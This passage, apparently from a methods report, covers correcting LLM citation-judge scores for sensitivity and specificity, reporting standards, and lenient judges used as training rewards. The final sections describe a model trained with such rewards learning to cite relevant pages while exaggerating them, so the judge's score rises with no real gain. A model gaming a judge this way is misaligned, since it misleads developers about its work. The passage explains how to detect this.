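Passage length could also contribute. Goo and colleagues split long passages into overlapping sections for DeBERTa-NLI and accepted a claim if the model judged that any section supported it. According to the documentation of citeformer, a citation-checking tool that uses the same model, this raises false acceptances because each extra section is another chance for a wrongly high score. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of single sections, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept 26% of passages with ten sections. Splitting can't explain GPT-4o's figure, because GPT-4o received each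 passage whole. A simpler explanation, which may apply to all three judges, is that the models had the passages when they wrote their sentences, so good citations may have been easier to recognise than SciFact's.

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict judges rejecting good citations, and point to DeBERTa-NLI's sensitivity of 25% on SciFact. Strict judging may have raised the rate, but sensitivity can't have been that low here, because a judge that accepted only a quarter of good citations would have called at least 75% of them unsupported, far more than 18%.

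Software can hide this kind of failure. Lee and colleagues truncate their interval to between 0 and 1, as is usual for a proportion, so a program that truncates the estimate too would print 100% instead of 361%. Evaluators should look at the estimate before truncation and check that the reported share lies between the judge's false acceptance rate and its sensitivity. Passing this check doesn't prove that the rates are right, since the invented judge above passed it easily.

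### Giving a range

An evaluator who doubts that the control set's error rates apply can try several plausible ones. The table shows what a reported share of 75.5% would mean:

| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 95% | True share if sensitivity is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.5% | 78.9% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 77.1% | 87.3% |

With a sensitivity of 95%, the true share of correct citations could be from 64.5% to 77.1%, depending on how many bad citations the judge catches. If sensitivity is also uncertain, the upper end rises to 87%. Neither range includes sampling error, which would widen both.

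The evaluator should set the specificity range from measurements. The high value could come from testing the judge on FEVER claims paired with their subject's own page, and the low value from testing it on slightly exaggerated claims. If a conclusion holds across the whole range, for instance that fewer than 90% of a system's citations support their claims, it doesn't depend on which control set is more realistic. A conclusion that one system beats another by three points would seldom hold, because the judge's error rates may also differ between the two systems.

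### What to state with a score

Goo and colleagues argue that two citation scores are comparable only if both papers state which judge and procedure they used, including the model version, the prompt, any cut-off, and how much of each page the judge read.

Reports of citation correctness also need to state their scoring rules. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of scientific answers with two citation scores. One counts citations that support their claims fully or partially, and the other counts only claims that their citations support in full. The benchmark can also award half credit when a system gives only a source's title. All three choices are defensible, but a reader who does not know them could mistake a difference in rules for a difference in systems. Readers also need to know how uncited sentences are scored. At TREC, these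 sentences lowered the score for how well citations covered the answer but did not change the score for the citations themselves.

Fiedler's checklist for studies that use a judge covers the statistics. Authors should say whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method. They should give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and describe the labelled set behind them. They should also explain which sources of uncertainty the interval around the final score includes. For the invented system, a short statement could read:

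> The judge accepted 755 of 1,000 citations (75.5%), with partial support counted as no support. On 400 labelled citations from the previous version of the system, its sensitivity was 95% (interval 91–97%) and its specificity was 70% (63–76%), giving a J of 0.65. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of supported citations to 70% (64–76%). This interval includes the uncertainty in both samples, and the correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions of the system.

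To compare two systems, Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each and reporting the difference in J with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the same error rates can't be used for both systems. The interval excluded zero in the biology test, where raw scores put the better model, Gemma, 12.7 points behind. Applying shared error rates to Gemma widened that deficit to 33 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points, when the true lead was 4.8.

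Similar J values don't guarantee that a correction with shared rates will be accurate either. On mathematics questions, Gemma led by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. When the measurements look bad, Fiedler advises authors to weaken their claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

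### Lenient judges as training rewards

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leung and colleagues list earlier work that applied this to citations. WebGPT, an early question-answering model with web access, learned from people's preferences between cited answers. In a 2022 project by Menick and colleagues, the reward was a separate model's verdict on whether a quotation supported a claim.

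When a judge wrongly accepts a citation in an evaluation, the count of correct citations rises by one, but the same error in training teaches the model to write more citations like it. Leung and colleagues expect that rejecting good citations in training will leave the model with too few rewards to learn from, and perhaps make it hedge or cite less.

Judge errors can misdirect a large share of the reward. In the benchmark, 43% of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted, and so would have rewarded, were unsupported, compared with about 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both shares would be lower if the system being judged produced fewer unsupported citations.

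Training the model can also make the judge's measured error rates out of date. Suppose 30% of a model's citations are bad, half because the page is irrelevant and half because the claim exaggerates what the page says. The judge rejects every irrelevant page but accepts 60% of the exaggerations, so its specificity is 70%. If its sensitivity is 95%, reported citation correctness is 75.5%. The model then learns in training to replace the irrelevant pages with relevant ones and exaggerate what they say. Only 70% of its citations are correct, as before, but the judge's specificity falls to 40% and reported correctness rises to 84.5%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 84%, so the citations still appear to have improved when they haven't.

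It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Leung and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which gains under a weak judge disappeared when stronger judges scored the same model. They also cite earlier work in which a strong model improved even though it learned from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Their own study tested judges but did not train any model on their verdicts.

When a model is trained using the judge's scores, a developer can check whether its citations have improved by having people label a random sample from before and after training. If the judge's score rises and the human score does not, the model has learned to produce citations the judge accepts without making them more correct. Rerunning the judge on FEVER would not reveal this, because the judge and FEVER's claims are the same as before training.
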